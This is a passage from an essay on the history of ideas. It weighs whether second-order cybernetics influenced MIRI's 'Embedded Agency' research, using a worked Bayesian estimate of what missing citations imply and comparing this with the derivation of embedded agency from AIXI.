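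Comparisons like these are weak evidence of influence because the people who made them already knew both ideas. Anyone who searches two large literatures for matching sentences will find some, even if neither group had heard of the other. *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language* (Reason, 2021) took a more careful approach to a similar question. Critics had complained that LessWrong "badly reinvented" much of analytic philosophy, and Reason had offered bounties for clear precedents in mainstream philosophy for ideas that Yudkowsky or Alexander had put forward as their own. A precedent shows only that someone had the idea earlier, so the bounties couldn't establish whether Yudkowsky or Alexander had read the earlier work or reinvented the idea.

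### How much can a missing citation prove?

The complaint about reinvention also suggests that LessWrong writers may leave out sources they ought to cite. Suppose, purely for illustration, that we start with a 20% probability that second-order cybernetics influenced "Embedded Agency". If it did, there is a 50% chance that the bibliography omits it, because authors forget things and pick up ideas in conversation. If it didn't, the bibliography will certainly omit it. After we find no cybernetician on the list, the probability of influence is

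(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.1/0.9, or about 11%.

The agenda and Soares's paper don't cite a cybernetician either, which would lower this to about 3% if their bibliographies were independent evidence. They aren't, because both papers also came from MIRI, and Soares worked on both. The 50% may also be too low. Only seven of Demski and Garrabrant's 63 sources date from before 2000, so they could easily have left out an influence from the 1970s.

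Cybernetics may also have become too familiar to cite, though this explanation fits its first-order ideas better than its second-order ones. Cosma Shalizi's notebook entry *Cybernetics* (1996) calls cybernetics a science that "seems to have dissolved into the others", leaving behind ideas that are now common knowledge. His examples are feedback, a word people use without citing Wiener, and the need for a channel of information. Both are first-order ideas, and in 2021 he added that he had been too optimistic about how widely people had absorbed even these. The claim that a description must include its describer is much less familiar to engineers, so someone who took it from von Foerster would have had more reason to acknowledge him.

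Researchers in this area name cyberneticians when they use their work. Richens and colleagues, for example, cite Conant and Ashby's theorem even though they think it proves very little. The bibliographies are therefore some evidence against influence from second-order cybernetics, but the best reason to doubt it is that Soares, Orseau and Ring show step by step how they reached embedded agency from AIXI. A letter, reading list or recollection showing that one of them had encountered von Foerster's work would be stronger evidence of influence than any number of new resemblances between the two fields.
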